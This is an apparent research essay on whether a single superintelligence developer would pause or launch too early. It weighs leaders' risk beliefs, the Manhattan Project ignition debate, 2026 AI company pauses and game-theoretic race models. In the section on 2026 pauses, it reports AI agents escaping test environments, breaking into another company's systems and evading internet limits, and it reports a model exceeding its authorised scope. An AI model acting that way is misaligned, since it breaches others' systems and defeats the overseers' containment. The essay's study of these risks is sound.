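Even if somebody is certain to build a superintelligence, a leader may still be better off not building one now. Suppose that the leader would otherwise live another 50 years, that a launch today has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and that if this leader refuses, somebody else will launch an equally dangerous system in ten years. Launching now gives the leader 0.6 × 50 = 30 expected years. Refusing gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34, because the leader gets the ten years even if the later launch kills everyone. With these numbers, going first makes sense only if the leader's own launch has less than a 32% chance of killing everyone.

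"Someone else will do it" is therefore mostly a claim that the leader would be more careful than another developer. For this argument to give a break-even risk of 60%, the leader would have to be sure that another developer would launch in 20 years and kill everyone.

The belief can also help cause the race it predicts. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December, giving Google a new rival.

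Amodei's position has shifted within a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that other companies would build it nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw room only for a slight moderation, with democracies denying chips to autocracies and using the extra time to be careful. In a detailed critique, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that this ruled out trying to do very much.

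By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down, partly because AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei then proposed legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still thinks that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but he seems to have given up the idea that its pace is fixed too.

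In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and says that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. But he notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and questions whether the industry should set its own limits.

### What is left of the excuse without rivals

A sole developer exists only if somebody has already stopped its competitors or left them far behind, so its leader can't easily claim that stopping competitors is impossible. They can still fear that competitors will start again or catch up.

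A distant competitor may not be a good reason to hurry either. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. If the front-runner has a long lead and fears catastrophe enough, it does best to pause even while the other state races. They also find that states are more inclined to race when they are sure superintelligence is possible, and that moderate doubt makes pausing rational in more cases.

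A hidden programme would be harder to judge. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a large secret programme to make them. For AI, a hidden rival could start with the sole developer's own model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, developers may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights. Thieves would still need many advanced chips to run and improve the stolen model. Barnett and colleagues' own evidence that models follow computing power suggests that strict chip controls would hold the thieves back.

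A leader who wants to launch can always imagine a hidden rival that nobody has found. An outside body that gains nothing from a launch, such as an intelligence service or an inspectorate, should therefore estimate the danger from hidden rivals.

In a joint project, the most likely future rival is a member that leaves, taking trained staff and perhaps data centres with it. If there is a 5% chance each year that a member breaks away and launches, and a 50% chance that its launch kills everyone, the hazard is 2.5% a year. Under the timing rule, the remaining members would then launch at a risk of 20%. An agreement that cut the chance of a breakaway to 1% a year would lower the hazard to 0.5% and the launch risk to about 5%. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would be the hardest member to keep in the project, because it would have half of the data centres. The other members' kill switches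 would help only if the United States couldn't disable them first.

The leader may also distrust their successor. An American president, who can be elected only twice, may think that the next one will launch anyway, and less carefully. But a successor inherits the safety work. If that work cuts a 40% risk by 10% a year, the risk after ten years is about 14%, and waiting gives the present leader 44 expected years of life, against 30 from launching now. Even if the successor threw away all of the progress, waiting would still give 34. Launching now would be justified only if the leader expected the successor to make the system considerably more dangerous than it is today, and a leader who feared that could instead write consent rules that bind the successor.

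## How leaders have acted when the danger included them

The decision rule gives the choice a self-interested leader ought to make, but real leaders may choose differently. Few people have had to decide whether to go ahead with something they thought might kill everyone, including themselves. The scientists who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, faced that decision in 1942, and the heads of the leading AI companies say they face it now.

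### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb heated the air enough to start this fusion, the energy released might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

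J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, called it a terrible possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. The two agreed they needed more experiments to be sure, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024) in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe remembered the train journey as being in 1942, and Wiescher and Langanke give the same year, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it in July 1943.

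Teller later put another physicist, Emil Konopinski, on the problem at Los Alamos. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report in August 1946. They compared the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose:

1. Fusing nitrogen nuclei throw out fast fragments, which collide with other nuclei and keep the air hot.
2. Some of that heat passes to the electrons in the air.
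3. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
4. The fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that every sufficiently energetic direct hit would cause fusion. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin of safety shrank as the air got hotter, but heating a large enough ball of air to the worrying temperatures would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material. The first bomb, tested in July 1945 at the Trinity site in New Mexico, contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

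Konopinski and his colleagues still ended their report by recommending further work, because their argument was complicated and had too little experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the nuclei fused less readily than Konopinski's group had assumed.

### The limit attributed to Compton

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. She quoted him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". She also wrote that he had set a limit on the risk he would accept. Nautilus gives her figure as three in a million, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

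The limit may never have existed. Bethe said that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article also match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is doubtful how much of the interview took place. But Bethe accepted that Compton had been frightened, and thought Compton kept worrying because he never saw the calculations.

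It is less clear how confident the others were. Daniel Ellsberg claims in his book on nuclear war planning, as quoted by the blog Future and Cosmos (2018), that Enrico Fermi, the leading experimental physicist in the group, did not share Bethe's certainty. But Bethe remembered that Fermi did not believe in the danger and took bets on the end of the world just before the Trinity test to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, watched the test and was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

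If the limit was real and was three in a million, running that risk would shorten the expected life of someone with 40 years left by about an hour. The baseline leader in the decision rule would accept a 20% risk, almost 70,000 times as high. A person who set a limit like Compton's must have been thinking about much more than his own survival, and the remark about mankind fits this. If Buck quoted him accurately, Compton would rather have lost the race, which conflicts with Tan's model, in which racers ignore a shared disaster.

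Even this strict limit, a chance of three in a million, was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. Nobody consulted the people who might die. Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, told The Real News Network that no scientist came forward to warn of the danger. The same few people estimated the risk, decided how much of it was acceptable, and ran the project.

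Germany's leaders also heard of the problem. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stop, and got no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of ruling over a glowing star. But Hitler also joked about it, and Nautilus attributes the weakness of the German bomb effort to doubts that a bomb would be ready in time to affect the war.

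The American case gives some support to the idea that people take a danger seriously when it includes them. Oppenheimer reacted within days, and the project gave capable physicists time to study a problem that had nothing to do with making the bomb work. But they could answer most of the question with pencil and paper. There is no equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and AI leaders have kept going despite much higher estimates of the risk. Amodei's 25% chance that things go really badly is about 80,000 times the limit attributed to Compton.

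### After Germany was known to have no bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. IEER's *Always the Target* argues that the émigré scientists who played central roles, including Fermi, Bethe and Leo Szilard, all joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. The project is therefore a rare case that shows what happens when the feared rival drops out.

By late 1944, it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said he had worked on the bomb only because he feared the Germans. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The museum describes him as the only scientist who left on moral grounds. The work continued through Germany's surrender in May 1945, the Trinity test in July,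 and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

*Rotblat Account* gives the reasons Rotblat heard from colleagues for staying on the bomb project. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists there had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. This is one man's impression, and he had a reason to see his own choice as the exception.

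His account of a dinner in March 1944 suggests another explanation. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said there that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. If so, the project still had a rival, but one that might build a bomb later instead of one that was already trying to. The war with Japan was another reason for speed, although Japan was not close to having a bomb.

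The case is therefore weaker evidence against a sole developer than it first seems. After 1944, the danger of the bomb also fell mostly on Japanese cities, and the builders had no reason to expect it to kill them. They believed they had dealt with the one danger that included them. The case does show that a large project can continue after the reason for starting it is gone. After a race ends, curiosity, careers and a new enemy may be enough to keep the project going, even if its leader joined the race reluctantly.

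From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. In early 1946 the Navy was planning to explode one under water, and some people again worried about ignition. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote to Bethe that the argument for running even the slightest risk of catastrophe looked exceedingly weak to an outsider. He worried mainly that the public might turn against science if it found out how thin the evidence was. Bethe (1946) explained in a magazine article that March why neither air nor water could ignite. The Navy exploded its underwater bomb in July, three weeks before the date on Konopinski's report, which still recommended better experiments.

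The history of the hydrogen bomb better supports the case for a sole developer. Teller pushed for the bomb throughout these years, but progress was slow until the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949. Five months later, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, overruling Oppenheimer and other advisers. The lack of a rival probably wasn't the only cause of the delay, since many scientists had returned to their universities and nobody yet had a workable design. Still, a new rival made the government hurry, as one would expect from the argument about racing.

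### What AI companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

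Anthropic also had incidents in which its models reached real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was wider, and by 25 September the company had stopped most training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around limits on its internet access during a training run five days earlier. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer involving American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it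 had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | What it did in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training for several weeks | Released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
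| By 25 September | OpenAI | Most work with its most capable models | Gave no date for resuming |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept GPT-6 Astra as its flagship |

The early pauses did not keep products off the market for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra sixteen days after announcing its first pause, and two days after rating the model's hacking ability in the most dangerous category of its own scale, but it restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The later decisions were greater sacrifices, because one had no end date and the other gave up a planned product.

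Agreeing to a two-week pause is weak evidence of how much a leader fears for their own life. At Altman's age, the yearly risk of dying is about 0.3%, so waiting two weeks adds about a 1 in 9,000 chance of dying before the launch. Anyone who thought the pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than that should agree to it on selfish grounds alone, so a slightly worried leader would make the same choice as a terrified one.

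The real cost of a pause is commercial, as Altman and Brockman pointed out in November.

### A pledge that depends on having a lead

In February 2026, before these incidents, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have before it develops more dangerous models. The old version committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. As Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported, the new version drops that commitment when Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor.

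Anthropic's written reason for not promising to pause is that somebody else would catch up. This is close to a case for having a sole developer, because a developer with no rival could not give that reason. If the company means what it wrote, it would promise to pause again once it had a long lead.

But the change also shows how easily a developer can revise such a promise. Anthropic wrote the original pledge, judged when to apply it, and removed it when competition made it hard to keep. A sole developer could do the same under pressure from an impatient government or an ageing leader. Six months after removing the pledge, Anthropic still paused some of its training, so the pledge was not its only reason to pause.

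On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right".

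The two companies thus committed to the step that doesn't require them to slow down. The collective action problem would explain this, because a company can admit an inspector without falling much behind its competitors but loses ground by slowing down alone. A wish to look careful without giving much up would also explain it. Amodei's later support for a legal speed limit is evidence against this second explanation, since a law would bind Anthropic too, but a limit on everyone may suit a company that is already ahead.

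ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied there was no need for an industry-wide slowdown, and had pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He might be right that companies can handle their own problems one at a time, but delaying one model does nothing about the pressure to release the next one.

### The people who would oversee a joint project

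If several governments owned the only frontier project, its most powerful overseers would be heads of state, and under MacAskill's plan the American president would have the most influence. In mid-September, after Amodei's essay appeared, Axios reported that Donald Trump had rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On 26 September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI.

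Taken literally, the first remark makes AI safety depend entirely on one man's confidence in his own judgement. But presidents often speak to please investors and voters, and Trump was speaking while the United States was competing with China. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China on superintelligence. On the day he promised not to stifle AI, Trump also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies covering internal controls and outside auditors.

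These steps suggest that Trump takes accidents seriously enough to want warning of them, but they don't show that he would delay a launch. An incident channel helps governments respond after something has gone wrong, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. No head of a major power has yet held up a frontier model because it might kill people everywhere, including himself, so there is no direct evidence of what one would do.

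### Fear for oneself and other motives

An airline grounds a type of aircraft after an accident to avoid another crash, lawsuits and empty seats, even if its directors never fly on it. The AI companies' pauses could have similar causes, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which one was behind a given pause.

Security concerns best explain the timing of the pauses. Both companies stopped the kinds of work in which their agents had escaped, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run after strengthening its controls. A company has to repair a faulty test environment whether or not its chief executive expects superintelligence to kill anyone.

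Legal risk probably contributed to the August pause as well. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the incident. A Senate inquiry into the incident began only in September, so it can't explain the pause, though it may have made the company more cautious afterward.

OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion in late September, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. A pause might help the company's reputation by reassuring investors that it was in control of its models, or hurt it by making them wonder why it needed to pause.

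Staff pressure is the motive closest to fear of catastrophe. Some senior researchers had said publicly that their companies were not ready to continue at full speed, and in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. A chief executive who doesn't share that fear may still have to act as if he did, because he needs researchers who do to build the next model.

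If AI leaders feared for themselves, the clearest sign should be that they gave up something valuable before anyone outside the company was harmed. OpenAI came closest to this when it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed the model exceeding its instructions. But customers wouldn't want such a model either, so ordinary business reasons are enough to explain the decision. The incidents of 2026 therefore show that AI leaders will stop for some dangers, but not that they stopped because they feared for their own lives.

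These companies paused even though their rivals could use the time to catch up, so a developer without rivals might pause more readily and for longer. But several of the motives above came from customers who could switch to other companies, from investors, and from regulators who could investigate the company without depending on it. A government project with no competitors would face less of this pressure, and might be able to keep its accidents secret.

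The Manhattan Project shows how secrecy can weaken pressure from staff. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file of accusations that he planned to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat easily disproved them, but the official still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. So the scientists who stayed did not hear, at the time, the only argument for stopping that had led a colleague to leave. Coxon, by contrast, could publish his reasons on the day he left.

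## How much these beliefs matter once there is no race

The companies that paused work in 2026 all had competitors, so their pauses can't show what a leader without rivals would do. A mathematical model by the economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), can give a rough answer by separating the danger caused by racing from the danger caused by a leader's beliefs.

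### What the race adds

Gan models several companies during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, a company puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the period lasts 18 months. These figures follow a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed.

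The danger is a monthly hazard, or chance of catastrophe. Part of it comes from having a dangerous model in use and grows with each month of use. The rest comes from training stronger models and grows with each advance in capability. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. Safety research lowers the hazard of every later model, and a year of research at the usual rate cuts it to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. A slower company therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

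Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. A company accepts the delay if this value is above its hurdle, the smallest reduction that makes the delay worthwhile. In the main scenario, the value of a month falls as development slows, so a company keeps slowing down until the value falls to its hurdle.

If one rule sets the pace for everybody, the companies take the whole hazard into account and lose only time by delaying, so their hurdle is the discount rate, 0.25% a month. If three companies choose separately, each one's speed adds only a third of the total hazard, but the company keeps the full benefit of its own earlier arrival. That triples the hurdle to 0.75%. A commercial prize that favours early arrival adds another 7.5 percentage points, so the hurdle in a race is about 8.3%.

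The three racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% risk. Without the prize they take 55 months and the risk is 12%, and under a common rule they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. Removing the prize alone closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, removing the prize closes 69% of the gap.

These percentages depend on which cause Gan removes first, because racing at full speed requires both the prize and the neglect of hazard. If each company counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%, closing about 61% of the gap in the main scenario.

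### A leader who sees part of the danger

A sole developer collects the prize whenever it finishes, so the prize gives it no reason to hurry. If it counts the whole hazard, it chooses the same pace as the common rule. Gan assumes that everyone knows the hazard, so the calculation that follows extends the paper's formula and is not one of its results.

Suppose a leader perceives only a fraction f of the hazard, and let r be the discount rate and V the value of a month. The leader thinks another month of delay is worth f × V and accepts it only if that is more than r. The true value of the month must therefore exceed

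r / f.

This agrees with Gan's first proposition, in which N companies with no prize for speed stop slowing down when V = N × r. Counting one Nth of the hazard has the same effect as perceiving one Nth of it, so a sole developer whose leader perceives a third of the hazard behaves like one of the three companies without a prize, with a hurdle of 0.75%.

Gan's other cases are more points on the same curve. Each row below assumes that the actual risk at full speed is 75%. The second column converts f into the risk the leader would believe full speed carries.

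| Share of the hazard perceived | Believed risk at full speed | Hurdle, per month | Time to finish | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
| 33% | 37% | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| 9% | 12% | 2.75% | 37 months | 33% |
| 5% | 7% | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 6.8% | 22 months | 66% |
| 3% | 4% | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0% | 0% | Never met | 15 months | 81% |

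A leader has to underestimate the hazard by 97% to go as fast as the three racing companies. That means believing that full speed carries a 4% risk, which is close to the median answers of the surveyed AI researchers (5%) and the tournament's AI experts (3%). Those answers covered many possible futures, and Gan points out that an estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher. A leader who used the 5% figure anyway would finish in 22 months, at an actual risk of 66%.

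If the true risk at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle is only 1.7%, and a leader reaches it by perceiving about 15% of the hazard, which again means believing the risk is about 4%. The leader's pace is the same in both cases because it depends on the believed risk.

Ordinary optimism does much less harm. A leader who learns from good and bad news at the rates measured in the laboratory ends up believing the risk is 33% when the evidence supports 40%. This leader perceives 78% of the hazard, so the hurdle rises only from 0.25% to 0.32%.

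### What the other beliefs do to the hurdle

The fraction f can also represent how much of the loss a leader would mind. In the decision rule, a successful launch was worth 50 years. If a leader has 50% confidence that AI would be a good successor, catastrophe is worth 20 years to them, so they would lose only 60% of the value of success. This is roughly the same as f = 0.6 as long as the total hazard is small. If the leader is certain that AI would be a good successor, catastrophe is worth 40 years, which lowers f to about 0.2 and raises the hurdle to 1.25%.

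A leader who thinks catastrophe is as good as success has no reason to hold back, so they put as much computing power as they can into capability research. In Gan's scenario, 5% always goes to safety, so the most they can put into capability research is 95%, and the risk of catastrophe is 81%. A sole developer under this leader would be slightly more dangerous than three racing companies.

Age raises a leader's discount rate. A man of 80 has about a 6% chance of dying each year, or 0.5% a month. If he cares only about living to see the launch, this raises his monthly hurdle from 0.25% to 0.75%, the same as that of a patient leader who thinks the danger is a third of its real size. If he also underestimates the danger that much, his hurdle is 2.25%. Expecting a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war adds less than 0.1 points a month.

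The hope of vast power or a 1,400-year life doesn't change the hurdle, because making success more valuable increases the losses from delay and from catastrophe in the same proportion. These hopes matter when the alternative is never to launch, but the companies in Gan's model always finish eventually and choose only how fast.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the figures as a scenario, not as estimates of any company's risk. Each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so the model can't represent a leader who builds a system quickly and then pauses before using it. It also leaves out any danger after the takeoff period. The hazard in the model doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each project added its own hazard, closing two of the three would reduce the risk further.

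The results also depend on the assumed length of the takeoff. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no version of the prize makes 50% research a stable choice for racing companies. The comparison between f and the race is therefore least reliable for a very fast takeoff, when a leader's mistakes would be hardest to correct.

The most important assumption is that safety research works. If the companies learned nothing from it, delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous models, and even the common rule would not slow the companies down.

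### When lower fear turns restraint into racing

In Gan's model, a moderate underestimate raises the risk gradually. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe a situation in which such an underestimate could change behaviour abruptly. Two firms watch each other's progress and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, lower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger until the leading firm moves ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

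A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard:

1. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by this amount, which is more than the hazard costs them.
2. Above (1 − g)α, mutual racing breaks down. A firm gives up this much profit growth when it slows down against a rival that never does, and the hazard is now large enough to justify the loss.
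3. Between the cutoffs, either outcome can last. Each firm has reason to slow down if the other will, and to race if the other will.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They also prove that a higher hazard, faster safety progress and greater patience either strengthen the case for restraint or leave it unchanged.

Both firms in the paper know the true hazard. Suppose instead that the true hazard is 1.2 but both firms perceive only half of it, or 0.6. They could then either keep pace with safety or fall into a race. If they perceive only a third, or 0.4, they will race, even though the danger is the same and neither firm has become more hostile.

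Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse the case of a single firm, but if a merged project earned what the two firms earn together when they are level, it would keep pace with safety whenever it perceived a hazard above 0.5. If the true hazard were 1.2, the project could perceive less than half of it and still hold back, whereas two rivals can rule out a race only if they perceive at least 83% of it. Merging therefore leaves much more room for error, but the project would still race if its estimate fell far enough.

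### Safer than a race, but safe enough?

The case for a sole developer includes the claims that it would be safer than a race and that it would stop or slow down early enough. Mistaken beliefs weaken the second claim far more, because the people in a race have them too.

If all three racing companies perceive a third of the hazard, their hurdle triples to about 25%. They reach the 95% limit on capability research, and the risk is 81%, compared with 12% for a sole developer with the same bias. For any bias that everyone shares, the sole developer's hurdle stays far below the racers', but its safety advantage disappears if the bias is extreme. A sole developer whose leader perceives about 2.4% of the hazard has a hurdle of 10.6% a month. Four racing companies in Gan's model hit the 95% limit at that hurdle, so the sole developer would too. A sole developer would be as dangerous as a race among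 companies that perceive the full hazard if its leader perceived about 3% of it.

An experiment offers some support for the idea that competition itself makes people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and unsafe choices raised a participant's own chance of a setback. The researchers concluded that a taste for risk alone didn't explain the unsafe choices, and that early momentum, reactions to the opponent and the fear of falling behind also mattered. But the setback affected only the person who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people act when they would share the disaster.

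One careful leader also achieves little in a race. In Gan's model, if one company slows to the common pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If the same person led the only developer, they could reduce the risk to 6%.

When one person has this much influence, the risk depends heavily on who that person is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the leader sees no loss in catastrophe, and that otherwise the leader sees the danger accurately. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 81%, or about 13%. That is more than double the 6% risk if the leader certainly sees the danger accurately, but still far below the risk in the race.

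The claim that a sole developer would slow down early enough is much weaker. Even a leader who recognizes the whole hazard accepts a 6% risk, because the benchmark includes only what the companies would lose. Ordinary people's break-even risk was about 2.4% in the earlier example where success was worth one extra year to them. A leader who recognizes only a third of the hazard finishes 14 months sooner and doubles the risk to 12%.

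Even a distant rival raises the risk. If the companies can agree to delay by at most 12 months, perhaps because a foreign competitor is a year behind, the best shared pace takes 30 months and carries a 47% risk. The leaders of a Western joint project could fully understand the danger and still face this limit if China stayed outside.

### Whose estimate decides in a joint project

A joint project replaces one leader's estimate with several, and its voting rule affects which estimate determines the outcome. Suppose nine governments each estimate the risk of a launch, and each would approve it if its estimate were below 20%. If any member can launch alone, the most optimistic one decides. Under majority rule the median member decides, and if every member has a veto, the most cautious one does.

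Each estimate in the table has an assumed standard deviation of ten percentage points. In one column, the true risk is 40% and the members' estimates are right on average. In the last column, the risk is the same, but the members share a bias and estimate it at 20% on average.

| Members who must agree | Typical deciding estimate, with no shared bias | Chance of a launch, no shared bias | Chance of a launch, shared bias |
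|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 25% | 19% | 99.8% |
| Five of nine | 40% | under 1 in a million | 50% |
| Six of nine | 43% | about 1 in 90 million | 25% |
| All nine | 55% | practically zero | 0.2% |

A simple majority protects well against scattered mistakes, but it fails half the time against a shared bias. Governments in a joint project would probably share many of their mistakes, since they would rely on the same contractor, the same test results and often the same advisers. A veto is the only rule in the table that still works well when most members make the same mistake.

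Vetoes can also block a launch that all nine members would approve if they knew the true risk. If that risk is 10%, and each member has a one in six chance of estimating it above 20%, there is an 81% chance that at least one of them blocks the launch. Erring towards the veto still makes sense as long as members can revise their views, because they can vote again on a blocked launch but cannot reverse a catastrophe. A member could also use its veto to extract money or influence unrelated to safety.

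The rule for stopping matters as much as the rule for going ahead. If a project keeps running until two thirds of the votes favour a pause, optimists with just over a third of the votes can prevent one. If it instead halts at fixed points unless two thirds vote to continue, cautious members with just over a third can keep it halted.

The draft treaty in MacAskill's plan for Forethought does not list starting a training run or using a model inside the project among the decisions that need more than a simple majority. A general scaling policy, which needs two thirds of the votes, could cover these steps. If it doesn't, the United States could decide them based on its own estimate of the danger. In Gan's scenario, half of the full-speed hazard comes from training stronger models, so much of the danger could come before a deployment vote.

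### Estimates from outside the leadership

An independent risk assessment can correct a leader's underestimate of the hazard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a proposal by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse for a project run by the American government, recommends a team whose only job is to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, while other people manage the risk. She draws on a 1983 report by the National Research Council, which warned that value judgements about what risk to accept can distort estimates of how large the risk is. The council did not recommend entirely separate staff, because it feared that the two groups would stop talking to each other.

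Having separate assessors doesn't guarantee accuracy. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there is no established method for forecasting AI catastrophes and that experts disagree enormously. The assessors might also come from the same companies as the leaders. Even a good estimate won't help if a leader wouldn't mind the catastrophe, unless the assessors or a board can stop the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give a board of technical experts the authority to approve or refuse each new stage of the project. The project's staff would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe. The board would vote by supermajority before and after the main training run, before internal use and before giving a model more access. The Manhattan Project's advisory body on nuclear policy, the Interim Committee of 1945, had no such authority.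 It consulted four physicists, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding.

### Stopping rules agreed in advance

Leaders can also agree on stopping points before they are close to success and tempted to explain the danger away. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a sole developer could adopt a single set of thresholds without worrying that a less careful competitor would benefit.

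*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a cap on the monthly hazard, similar to an AI Futures Project proposal of 1% a month for each company. In its scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. A project that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17 months to bring the hazard under the cap, or about 34 months if that research were half as productive. In the slower case, a project that had to finish within 30 months to stay ahead of a rival would have to break the cap, but one with no rival could wait.

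The cap depends on an accurate estimate of the hazard. If assessors detect only half of it, a 1% cap allows a 2% risk, and a year at that level brings a 21% chance of catastrophe instead of 11%. Even a perfectly enforced 1% cap is lax by the standards of nuclear power. American regulators require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, which is a yearly risk more than a thousand times lower than the cap allows.

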